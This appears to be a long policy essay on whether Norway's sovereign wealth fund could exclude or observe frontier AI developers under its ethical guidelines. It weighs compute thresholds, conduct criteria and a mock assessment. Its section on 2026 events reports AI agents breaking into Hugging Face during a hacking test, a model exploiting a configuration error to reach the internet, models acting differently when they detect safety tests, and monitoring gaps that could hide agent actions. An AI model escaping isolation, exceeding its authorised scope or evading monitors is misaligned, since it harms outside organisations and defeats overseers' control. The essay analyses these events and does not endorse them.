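Unlike an autonomous weapon, a frontier model is a general tool, and the guidelines contain no test for adding such a tool to the list of excluded products. The existing entries suggest that it would need to meet four conditions: people can identify it, it does serious harm in normal use, Norwegians broadly agree that the fund should not profit from it, and there is a reasonably clear line between companies that make it and companies that don't.

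A frontier model is in some ways easier to identify than a key component of a bomb. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces in a long training run, advertises, and usually releases under a name and version number. But identifying the model does not establish its purpose, because the same file can run a tutoring service, write software or help an analyst choose targets, depending on its instructions and the programs connected to it. A rule against "AI development" would be even vaguer than one against frontier models, since it would also cover software that reads hospital scans.

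The normal-use condition is harder to meet. People mostly use frontier models for ordinary work such as drafting text and writing code. Someone who uses one to plan a crime is misusing it, much as a murderer misuses a rifle. If the weapons test applied, the developer would therefore stay in the fund.

Critics who fear a catastrophe can answer that they worry less about misuse than about a very capable system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend and that nobody can stop, even if every user behaves properly. If they are right, the danger arises in normal use. It would still differ in kind from the danger of cluster munitions, which do harm routinely. A model might answer billions of requests harmlessly before the one disaster these critics expect, and experts disagree about whether that disaster is likely.

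Politicians could also bypass the weapons test by listing frontier AI under its own heading. Tobacco and cannabis are already listed this way, with no mention of humanitarian principles. Mestad and colleagues quote the ministry's view that a product criterion should be limited to special cases where the population clearly shares the values behind it, so the case for listing frontier AI would depend on whether Norwegians agree about it.

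The government's decisions in 2021 give some idea of how strict this is. The Mestad committee saw arguments both ways on cannabis, which was illegal in Norway but newly legal in Canada. The government added it to the product exclusions because Norway prohibits its production and has ratified the international drug conventions. It left out alcohol and gambling because it saw no broad consensus for excluding them, although the committee had acknowledged that alcohol abuse greatly harms drinkers, their families and society.

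Frontier AI is much closer to alcohol than to cannabis in this respect. It is legal, many Norwegians use it, and Norges Bank uses AI tools to monitor the companies it invests in. In 2021, broad political unease about autonomous weapons did not get them onto the list, and unease about frontier models is less focused. Still, people can worry about a technology they use every day, and opinion could change quickly after a serious accident.

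### Who counts as a maker?

The weapons rule covers key components and the entities a company controls, and both would cause problems in a similar rule for AI. If that rule counted chips as key components, it would reach well beyond the companies that train models. According to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*, Stoltenberg told the Storting in November 2025 that the world's seven most valuable companies made up 16 percent of the fund's shareholdings. He named Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all train large models, and Nvidia and Broadcom design chips for training them, so a broad rule could exclude at least six of the seven.

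There are arguments for and against treating an AI chip as a key component. It falls between the specially designed canister of a cluster bomb, which the Council counted as one, and ordinary steel. It is designed for AI, but a weather service or a drug company can use the same chip. The Council has avoided similar problems before. In a passage that KLP quotes, it explained that it had not recommended excluding companies for certain parts of nuclear delivery systems, such as guidance and navigation, even though these could well be key components. It found it too hard to judge how far a company had adapted them to their purpose, or to draw workable limits between systems. It said its reasons were practical rather than principled.

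The simplest solution would be to cover only the company that trains the model, since it makes most of the decisions that affect what the model can do. The Mestad committee wanted a similar approach to autonomous weapons, focused on the companies that assemble the final product. Critics could fairly object that this leaves out the suppliers of the thousands of chips and the rented computing power needed to train a frontier model, but every product rule has to stop somewhere along the supply chain.

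Minority stakes are harder to classify. Microsoft has a large minority stake in the AI developer OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have stakes in another developer, Anthropic. On a literal reading, a minority investor would stay in the fund because it does not control the developer. Yet the fund has excluded companies that were partners in weapons joint ventures but did not own a majority. A rule that ignored minority stakes would let the fund profit from an AI developer by holding shares in the developer's largest backers.

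### Targeting software

AI made for autonomous weapons would meet the conditions more easily than frontier models in general. The Mestad committee argued that a supplier of software central to the decision to kill should face exclusion along with the weapon's manufacturer. It gave the example of an AI model that identifies or selects targets. A company would probably build such a model specifically for the weapon, so the company could not defend itself by pointing to civilian uses.

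This would apply to few frontier developers, at least for their main products. If a defence ministry adapts a general model for targeting, the developer has supplied a product with many uses, and the Council would have to examine the sale under the conduct criteria. If the developer trains a special version for the weapon itself, it looks much more like the supplier the committee had in mind. The committee cited a 2019 survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX that linked several large technology companies in the fund to potentially relevant work, but nobody had verified the links.

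The exemption for systems under human control would be the main loophole. The committee did not regard a system as autonomous if AI found the targets and a person still made the critical decisions about force. This is sensible in principle, but a manufacturer could simply add a button for an officer to press, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may barely consider each one. A usable rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs, which is one of the things governments have been unable to agree on.

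### Thresholds like those for coal

A rule could also cover AI development only above a certain scale. The fund's coal rule works this way, limiting both coal's share of a company's income or operations (30 percent) and the absolute size of its coal business. Unlike the weapons rule, it allows a moderate amount of the product. The Norwegian government's 2022 guidelines also require Norges Bank to consider a company's plans, including any to cut coal or expand renewable energy, and allow the fund to keep an excluded company's green bonds.

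The two kinds of limit would affect AI companies very differently, as three invented examples show. The last column uses a limit on training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model.

| Company | Income from AI models | Largest training run (calculations) | Over a 30 percent income limit? | Over a limit of 10^26 calculations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology giant | $20 billion of $400 billion (5%) | 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
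| Specialist developer | $9 billion of $10 billion (90%) | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Maker of small translation models | $0.8 billion of $1 billion (80%) | 10^23 | Yes | No |

For AI, an absolute limit is more sensible than a limit on the share of a company's income that comes from AI, because the income limit would exclude a harmless translation company but not a very large company with the largest training run.

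Lawmakers already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a 2025 California law uses 10^26 to define frontier models. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 4.5 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

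Compute has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training begins. But it has no fixed relation to harm, whereas a tonne of a given kind of coal releases roughly the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. A compute limit would also become outdated. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using only 1.25 × 10^25. A limit fixed at 10^26 would miss the new model, while a limit that fell every year would eventually cover companies that nobody meant to exclude.

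A capability threshold would track the danger more closely. The fund could, for example, exclude companies whose models can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. This is hard to measure because developers do much of the testing themselves, and a model's score can depend on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. The fund would exclude a company that tested thoroughly and published an alarming result, but could keep a careless rival. Independent testing would help, but the fund would still have to decide whether to count a dangerous ability that the developer had blocked with safeguards, and judging those safeguards would mean assessing the company's conduct rather than its product.

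### A ban on superintelligence

The most ambitious of the narrower definitions would cover companies that try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

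Like the weapons rule, an AI rule could cover companies that "develop" the product, so the fund could act before a superintelligence exists. Defining the product as superintelligence would also separate it from useful chatbots and coding tools, so the rule might win wider support than one against frontier models.

But it would be very hard to apply. A company could stop using the word "superintelligence" and carry on with the same research, and each step towards superintelligence may look like an ordinary improvement to a commercial model. Textron's case depended on the number and weight of its submunitions, but there is no comparably clear test for an AI laboratory's next training run.

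The statement is also weak evidence of a settled norm. A long list of signatures can show that a concern is serious and widely held, but the signatories did not have to agree on a legal definition or give up anything of their own. Many people also hope that superintelligence would cure diseases or make everyone richer, and no comparable hope complicated the case against cluster munitions. The signatories allowed for these possible benefits by making the ban conditional, so the statement supports a pause better than it supports calling the product inherently wrong.

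### Acting before a treaty

Supporters of an AI exclusion can point out that the fund sold its shares in cluster munitions makers three years before the treaty banning those weapons. Mestad and colleagues used that history to argue that the fund could also exclude autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. The precedent is good on that point and would apply equally to frontier AI.

The 2005 cluster munitions case does not show that the fund would exclude a product on a forecast alone. There was a gap in the law, but the Council had years of evidence of what the weapons did to people. Criminals have already used AI models for fraud and hacking, but this misuse is not evidence for the catastrophe that would justify excluding the product.

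Blinding lasers are a partial exception. They are on the fund's list, and governments banned them by treaty in 1995, before armies used them regularly. But doctors already understood very well what a laser does to an eye. In 2021, autonomous weapons had neither a treaty banning them nor a record of harm, and the Norwegian government declined to add them to the list. Frontier AI would face the same objection today. It is also a much less clearly defined product, and the fund has far more money at stake.

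It is arguably reckless to demand a record of harm when the first disaster might be the last. This is a strong argument for acting early, but the fund can do that without a product rule. It excluded the builder of the Rampal power plant under a conduct criterion before most of the expected damage had happened.

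## Could a frontier AI developer pose an "unacceptable risk"?

The Rampal recommendation suggests how someone could argue for excluding a frontier AI developer without any new rule. The argument has four premises:

1. The fund's conduct criteria cover harm that has not happened yet.
2. A disaster in which an AI model kills a great many people, through misuse or because its developer loses control of it, would be a violation serious enough for those criteria.
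3. Without safeguards, the developer would have too high a chance of contributing to such a disaster.
4. The developer's safeguards do not bring that chance down far enough.

If all four are true, the developer poses an unacceptable risk. The claim about future harm is hard to dispute, since the guidelines refer to risk and the Council has advised exclusion before the damage occurred. In its work plan for the year, the Council (Etikkrådet, 2026) gives priority to cases with a significant future risk. An opponent can object that at Rampal everyone understood how the damage would come about, while nobody has ever seen an AI catastrophe. That is a reason to doubt that a catastrophe is likely, but not that the rule covers future harm.

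### Which criterion would apply?

The human rights criterion is the obvious candidate for cases of misuse. The Council on Ethics has already applied it to cases in which online hate speech led to serious violence. The Council's plan for 2026 also mentions platforms on which people order and pay for the sexual abuse of children, and surveillance technology that repressive states use against journalists and minorities. The Council finds it very difficult to judge a company's contribution in such cases. It plans to focus on the worst abuses closely connected to a company, such as those involving surveillance tools adapted for a customer with a known record of misuse.

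A developer that sells the same model to millions of people has a much looser connection to any one of them. Kruhaug (2025), in *Etikkrådet*, reported for the news agency NTB that the Council sets a very high bar for excluding makers of general equipment unless they tailor it to the violation. But the Mestad committee accepted a looser connection when the violation is particularly serious and foreseeable, and mass murder with an engineered disease would certainly be serious. The human rights criterion could therefore cover a developer that knew its model gave this kind of help and released it anyway, but it would be hard to apply to one that had taken reasonable precautions and had never heard of the criminal.

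Loss of control fits the human rights criterion less well, because nobody decides to violate anyone's rights. But a factory owner who locks the fire exits is responsible for the danger even if he doesn't intend to kill the workers, and a developer seems similarly responsible if it knew what could go wrong. The guidelines also have a criterion for grave wrongs that the other criteria don't cover, and a catastrophe without a human culprit seems to fit it.

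This criterion covers "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". The Council on Ethics has called it the "umbrella criterion" and used it sparingly. Its list of published cases, *Other particular serious violation of fundamental ethical norms*, includes eleven companies it recommended for exclusion or observation between 2005 and 2024. Most had business in Western Sahara, a disputed territory that Morocco largely controls. Kosmos Energy and Cairn Energy, for example, were exploring for oil and gas off the territory's coast, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Recommendation to exclude Kosmos Energy Ltd. and Cairn Energy Plc*. The Council pays particular attention to projects that can help keep such a dispute unresolved.

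Three companies remain on Norges Bank's exclusion list under this criterion. The latest is Evraz, a steel producer with most of its mines in Russia. In its *Recommendation to exclude Evraz PLC from investment* (2024), the Council on Ethics found an unacceptable risk that the company was helping to maintain Russia's war against Ukraine. In cases connected with that war, the Council considers whether a company's contribution is significant and whether Russia would find it harder to fight without it.

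Semen Indonesia, Indonesia's largest cement producer, is a closer precedent for AI than Evraz or the companies in Western Sahara, which were already doing what the Council on Ethics objected to. It runs a limestone quarry, a clay pit and four cement factories in an area of Sulawesi whose caves contain some of the world's oldest rock art, according to the Council's *Observation report on PT Semen Indonesia (Persero) Tbk* (2024). Some of the art is at least 43,000 years old. The Council on Ethics (2023) examined how the company's operations might damage the art, but the data were weak and the company did not monitor the sites adequately.

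Despite the poor data, the Council recommended three years of observation, and the bank agreed in May 2023, according to Norges Bank's *Decision on observation* (2023). The Council considered "a lack of oversight" a significant risk in itself because the paintings were so valuable, and it called the risk of irreplaceable damage unacceptable unless the company took adequate steps to identify and reduce it. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Board Puts Indonesian Firm Under Observation* quotes the passage.

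Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could similarly argue that the possible loss is irreplaceable, that the measurements are poor, and that the developer cannot show it has the danger under control. The analogy is weaker on how the harm would happen. Archaeologists know where the caves are and roughly how a quarry can damage them, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a model would ever behave as critics fear.

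### Is there a norm to break?

It is hard to say which norm a developer would violate. The widely shared norm against killing people is not enough, because airlines and chemical companies also accept a small chance of killing people, and the fund owns shares in many of them. The argument therefore requires a norm about how much risk a developer may impose on others, and no treaty contains one. By contrast, in the cases about Western Sahara and Ukraine, the Council could rely on the right to self-determination and the ban on wars of aggression.

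The lack of a treaty need not prevent the standard from applying to a frontier AI developer. Etikkrådet measures companies against international conventions or recognised guidelines "where such exist", which leaves room for cases where they do not. It also adjusts to new norms as they emerge, and says that the 2022 global biodiversity agreement has become important in its assessments. The Mestad committee expected norms to keep evolving, according to *Values and Responsibility*, the Norwegian Government's English translation of the committee's report.

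For AI, the Council could begin with the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. It could also use the developers' own safety policies, in which they describe dangerous abilities and promise precautions. But companies can rewrite these policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the fund held companies only to their own promises, it would have had less to enforce against Anthropic after the change, even though the danger was the same, and it would be most lenient toward companies that had never promised anything.

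Objecting to missing precautions would be easier for the Council to defend than setting an acceptable level of risk. Engineers in many fields accept that nobody should run a hazardous experiment that could affect outsiders who have not agreed to it. A developer that fails to isolate a dangerous model breaks something close to that norm, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

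Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are largely judgements, and informed people disagree enormously, but their disagreement is a poor reason to treat the risk as negligible. Suppose one group of experts thinks a developer has a 10 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe over ten years, and a second group puts the chance at 0.01 percent. If the Council gave the first group only a tenth of the weight, its average would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 1 percent, which is a hundred times the second group's estimate.

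The same calculation shows the problem with averaging estimates. The pessimists account for nearly all of the 1 percent, so a small group with an extreme estimate could get almost any company excluded. The Council would need to distinguish well-founded fears from speculative ones, and the natural way is to look for evidence that parts of the feared chain of events have already happened.

The developer can also argue that its contribution is small because a competitor would build an equally dangerous model a few months later. The Graver committee rejected this kind of excuse with its example of a person who holds the door for a bank robber. A developer whose model caused a disaster could not excuse itself by saying that another company's model might have caused another disaster. However, under the Council's test for contributions to Russia's war, it matters whether alternatives exist. A developer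 whose model adds almost nothing to what criminals can already get elsewhere has a better defence than the first company to offer a new and dangerous ability.

### What happened in 2026

The Council's method in corruption cases suits AI developers fairly well. The Council first looks at serious incidents involving the company and judges from their frequency whether there is a pattern. It then examines the company's culture, its procedures and whether staff follow them. The Council would have had a good deal of material on frontier AI by the end of 2026.

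In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

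OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began to release the model with its most advanced hacking abilities blocked for the public.

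Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

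Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Military use of models is a separate concern. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, cites a *Washington Post* report of a possible link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used, but argued that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a person made the final decision. The Council would probably examine this under the criterion for war and conflict, and it would need much better evidence of what the model had done.

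Most of these events are better evidence of how carefully a company works than of whether it will contribute to a catastrophe.

| Event | Evidence about the company's care | Evidence about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI failed to isolate a hazardous test | Many agents can attack an outside system together, but these were not trying to hurt anyone |
| Astra reached the Critical level | OpenAI tested the model, reported the result and restricted access | The model has an ability that could do harm on a large scale |
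| A research model reached the internet | A configuration error, weeks after OpenAI had tightened its security | Slight, because access was limited and OpenAI contained the incident |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI gave up a product launch for safety reasons | A newer model was still hard to keep within its limits |
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | The company gave itself more freedom to continue without adequate safeguards | None directly |

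Several things would have to go wrong in succession for a loss of control to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period a developer has a 10 percent chance of letting a model escape. If it escapes, there is a 10 percent chance that it can do enormous damage. If it can, there is a 5 percent chance that it tries, and if it tries, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody stops it in time. Multiplying the four gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If someone concludes from the incidents of 2026 that the chance of escape is 50 percent, the total rises to 1 in 2,000.

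In this example, evidence of carelessness makes the estimated risk five times as large. But the estimate also depends on how likely an escaped model would be to try to do enormous damage and how likely people would be to stop it, and the incidents provide hardly any evidence about either. People regained control in the incidents that OpenAI has described, which is mildly reassuring about these models but less so about later ones that may be better at avoiding detection.

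### Do the safeguards reduce the risk enough?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that after July it accepted significant costs and delays and introduced unusually specific monitoring. Automated classifiers check the model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

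OpenAI's plan compares well with Semen Indonesia's because OpenAI has given numbers that an outsider could check. Etikkrådet (2024) reported that the cement company's draft plan for protecting the caves had no detailed and measurable procedures and no timetable when the Council's consultants read it in October 2023.

These numbers may not be good enough. An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take 360 actions in two 30-minute periods. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. An agent could have used one of them to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

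Clean test results may also mean less than they used to. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a short news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. The summary also reports a warning from the British government's AI institute that methods for monitoring models are advancing too slowly compared with the models. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer and anyone who relies on its figures will underestimate how badly the model behaves otherwise.

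The best evidence against the safeguards is that OpenAI lost control of a research model's internet access in September, after tightening its security in August. The Council has often found that a written policy does not change what happens in a company, and it would surely notice this. One failure during a difficult overhaul does not prove that the safeguards will never work, and OpenAI was right to stop the training. But so far it has given better evidence that it is trying to improve its safeguards than that they work.

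### Telling developers apart

Even if frontier development as a whole is too dangerous, the Council has to assess companies one at a time and needs a reason to treat one differently from its rivals. Safety ratings seem to offer one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a report in which seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no developer received an A in any category, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's report called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

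These grades do not help much with a decision about one company. If all nine fail on the risk that matters most, the fund has a reason to exclude either every developer it invests in or none of them. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so a sceptic would expect harsh grades, although outside experts gave them. The ranking also partly reflects how much companies disclose. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral, which came last, said the method did not suit the way it develops open models.

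Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a newer, narrower rating, an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether common tricks can get around the refusals. The index is useful evidence about everyday misuse, but a model with a perfect score could still break out of a badly isolated test environment, because nobody there has asked it for anything harmful.

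If the Council compared AI developers with one another, as it compared Walmart with other large companies, the better half of the industry would be safe from exclusion however dangerous it became. In the Semen Indonesia case, the Council instead judged the company's precautions against what the caves needed. It could judge AI developers in the same way, by asking whether each one isolates its tests, lets outsiders verify its repairs and stops work when a safeguard fails. Developers differ on these points, but any of them could meet this standard.

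### What about the benefits?

Frontier models help people write software and do research, and their supporters hope they will speed up medical progress. A developer could concede that it might, with a small probability, contribute to a disaster, but argue that it will probably save far more lives than it endangers.

The conduct criteria leave hardly any room for weighing benefits against harms. If a drug company used forced labour, the Council would not excuse it because the company's medicines had cured patients. But the drug company could make the same medicine without forced labour, while an AI developer may be unable to provide the benefits of a powerful model without some of the danger. The choice is then mostly about how fast to proceed, because more careful work takes longer.

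Whether delaying a model does more good than harm can depend on the probability of disaster, which is disputed. In a hypothetical case, a model would save 200,000 lives a year through medical research but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people, so the expected death toll is 100,000. A six-month delay for better safeguards would halve the risk, saving 50,000 lives in expectation, but 100,000 people would die because medical advances came later. The delay would therefore do more harm than good. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the delay would save 500,000 lives in expectation and would clearly be worthwhile.

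A fund that made this calculation would be trying to maximise lives saved, which the Graver committee did not ask it to do. The people who would die in a disaster also did not agree to the risk, and many would never have used the model. But the benefits do matter for whether a developer is acting wrongly at all, because it is much easier to condemn a company for refusing a cheap precaution than for failing to give up a valuable technology.

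### When candour counts against a company

Most of the evidence above concerns OpenAI, and the company itself disclosed much of it. OpenAI published its assessment of Astra, announced its pauses and notified the organisations that its agents had affected. It also acknowledged that more capable models are riskier to build and test in-house, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The Council could cite that acknowledgement in a recommendation against the company.

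A developer that looks less hard for incidents would have fewer to report. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year. Developer A detects and publishes 80 percent of them, and developer B 10 percent. An investor who counts published incidents sees eight at A and one at B. If A then cuts its incidents to five, it publishes four and still looks four times as bad as B, which still has ten. A fund that excluded A on this basis would penalize it for detecting incidents well and give other companies an incentive to detect fewer.

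The Council already has partial remedies for this, such as counting a company's silence against it. The Council says it wrote to Evraz many times about the Russian defence industry, received no answer, and took this into account when it recommended exclusion. It could send every large developer the same questions about escapes, unauthorised access and outside reviews, and treat a refusal to answer as a sign of higher risk. The Semen Indonesia case supports going further and treating a company's failure to monitor its own operations properly as part of the danger. B could not then defend itself by saying that it had found nothing.

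The Council could also assume that a developer has incidents at the industry's usual rate until it gives evidence of doing better. In the example, the Council would then start by assuming that B had ten incidents rather than one. This assumption is rough, and a safer company might resent it, but such a company could clear itself by letting outsiders investigate.

However, candour should not excuse everything. An escaped model endangers people outside the company just as much even if the developer publishes a good report afterwards. A company's first disclosure of a failure is mostly evidence of honesty, but by the third disclosure of the same failure, it is mostly evidence that nobody has fixed the problem. The Council can therefore credit a company's openness when judging its efforts to reduce the risk, and still decide that the risk is too high.

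Under the interim guidelines, the Council no longer publishes its risk assessments, which incidentally makes candour less risky for developers. A developer might show the Council internal test results that it would never want published in a recommendation. But an honest developer also gets no public credit if the Council judges it more favourably than a secretive rival.

### A mock assessment

The company in the following illustrative assessment is invented, as are all the facts about it. The assessment uses the rules that applied before November 2025 because the Council can't currently recommend exclusion or observation.

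The company is a listed developer of frontier models. In eighteen months, its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems three times during tests. Nobody was physically hurt, and the company disclosed each incident within a month. Its own evaluators could not rule out that its latest model would give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company added filters before release, but outside testers got past them twice and have not checked the latest repair. In its safety policy, the company promises a pause if safeguards fail, except when a competitor is close behind. It answered the Council's questions but would not share its full test results.

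*Severity.* A biological attack or a loss of control could kill a very large number of people, which would be serious enough under either the human rights criterion or the umbrella criterion. The three incidents were not serious enough under either one.

*Connection.* The company trains the model, decides who can use it and runs it on its own computers, so it would be directly responsible for an escape. Its connection to an attack by a customer would be looser, but it knows about this particular danger from its own tests.

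*Probability.* Another case of unauthorised access is likely. The Council cannot reliably quantify the chance of a catastrophe. It considers the chance low, but higher than at a company with effective isolation and filters.

*Prevention.* The company tests its models and is fairly open about the results. But its attempts to isolate them have failed repeatedly, no independent party has confirmed that its filters now work, and it has reserved the right to continue without adequate safeguards when competition is strongest.

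The result depends on how the Council reads the word "unacceptable".

| Reading of the standard | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company "can be expected" to commit a gross violation | More unauthorised access is likely but not gross, and a catastrophe would be gross but is unlikely | No action |
| Poor control over a danger to something irreplaceable is itself an unacceptable risk | The company has not shown that its safeguards work, but it is improving them | Observation |
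| Severity can make up for low probability | Even a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a million deaths means 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the company will not commit to a pause that would reduce it | Exclusion |

Under the "can be expected" reading, the fund could never act against a danger that is improbable in a given year, however severe. Letting severity make up for low probability avoids that problem. However, the Council has never published an exclusion that relied on a small probability of an unprecedented disaster, and the 1 in 1,000 figure used here is a guess.

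Past practice best supports observation, because the Semen Indonesia case also involved an irreplaceable loss, weak data and unfinished safeguards. The Council has nine employees and a budget of 20.3 million kroner, about 2 million dollars, so it could not test a frontier model itself. It commissioned an archaeological risk assessment in the Indonesian case, and it could similarly hire specialists to check whether outsiders had confirmed the repairs, whether the models had escaped again, and whether the company had removed the competition exception from its policy.

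Under this reading, the Council would have a strong reason to move to exclusion if there were a fourth escape through the same weakness or if the company barred the outside testers. If the testers failed to get past the filters for two years and the company had no further escapes, the Council could end the observation, even though nobody would yet know the probability of a catastrophe.

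## Exclude, observe or engage: what an investor can do about a risky AI developer

Norges Bank would most likely have placed the invented developer in the mock assessment under observation, but it could also have excluded the company, or kept the shares and pressed it to change. Exclusion stops the fund from profiting from a wrong, whatever the company does afterwards. Observation gives the Council on Ethics time when the evidence is still inconclusive. Active ownership, which investors usually call engagement, aims to change the company, so it has failed if the company answers investors but carries on as before. An investor who wants no part of the profits may therefore choose differently from one who wants safer AI, even if they agree about the risk.

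### What the measures have achieved

Exclusion achieves its own aim as soon as the fund has sold its shares, but it is harder to show that exclusion changes companies. The Council on Ethics reviews the excluded companies every year and recommends readmitting those that no longer meet the grounds for exclusion. Between 2015 and 2025, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice and readmitted 20. These figures don't give a success rate, because the fund had excluded some of the 20, such as Walmart and General Dynamics, long before 2015. A readmission also doesn't show that the exclusion caused the company to change. Walmart, for example, also faced lawsuits and bad publicity during its thirteen years outside the fund.

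In theory, selling shares puts pressure on a company by lowering its share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money. One investor's effect is probably small. Suppose investors in a company demand an annual return 5 percentage points above that of a safe bond, and the fund sells a 1.2 percent stake. The other shareholders then have to hold about 1.2 percent more. Even if they demanded a proportionally higher premium, it would rise only to about 5.06 points. If investors with 10 percent of the shares all sold, the premium would rise to about 5.6 points, which a company that needs a lot of new capital would notice.

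Exclusion therefore gets most of its influence from other investors copying it. Tollersrud calls the Council a kind of gold standard and writes that many countries have copied the Norwegian model. But they can copy the model without copying every decision, and a fund that follows an index would find it much harder to sell its shares in Alphabet than to sell those in a maker of cluster bombs.

Observation appears to have a better record. Of the twelve observations that ended between 2015 and 2025, ten ended because the risk had fallen and two ended in exclusion. But a company usually goes under observation because the case against it is uncertain, often because it has already begun to improve. If nine of those ten would have improved anyway, observation changed only one company. The two exclusions at least show that observation is not just a way to avoid excluding companies.

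Norges Bank also chose engagement for ten companies that the Council had wanted to exclude or observe. The Council doesn't report how those cases turned out, so its figures don't show how often engagement, the measure the Gjedrem committee prefers, succeeds.

### The case for talking first

As a general rule, the committee wants engagement to come before exclusion. Tollersrud reports that the committee also wants the bank to be very careful about how it announces an observation or exclusion, since either decision by so large a fund can be a heavy burden on a company.

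The committee also considered what the fund could lose by excluding the largest companies. Dagens PS's *Förslaget* reports that the committee cited a Norges Bank study, which found that the fund would have earned 533 billion kroner less between 2012 and 2025 if it had excluded Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. That is about 2.5 percent of the fund's value at the end of 2025, a serious loss for a country whose budget depends on the fund. But these companies did extraordinarily well in that period, and nobody knows whether they will beat the market again, so the study is a poor guide to what excluding them would cost from now on.

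Engagement suits AI developers better than it suited the builder of the Rampal power plant, because the plant's main problem was its location. An AI developer can take steps within weeks, such as isolating its tests better or letting outsiders check its repairs, and OpenAI rebuilt much of its security between July and October 2026.

The fund also owns shares in several competing developers, each of which can say it would slow down if its rivals did. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A shareholder in only one developer might resist, because the delay could hand the market to a competitor. The Norwegian fund would lose less, since it probably owns shares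 in the competitor too. It also owns shares in banks, hospitals and power companies that an AI disaster could damage, so it has a financial reason to want precautions that would reduce one developer's profits. Competition law may limit how far an investor can press rivals to hold back together.

Engagement's main weakness is that it has no natural end. A company can agree to a meeting, promise a review, publish the review and then agree to another meeting. If the bank decided beforehand what it wanted and by when, it would be much easier to tell whether the talks had failed.

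### What the fund owns

The fund is a large shareholder in almost every listed company that matters to frontier AI. The values below come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026). The percentages are relative to the fund's total value at the end of June, which was 22,683 billion kroner according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026).

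| Company | Role in frontier AI | Fund's stake (billion kroner) | Share of the whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs the chips | 612 | 2.7% |
| Alphabet | Trains models, owns part of Anthropic | 499 | 2.2% |
| Microsoft | Trains models, owns part of OpenAI | 347 | 1.5% |
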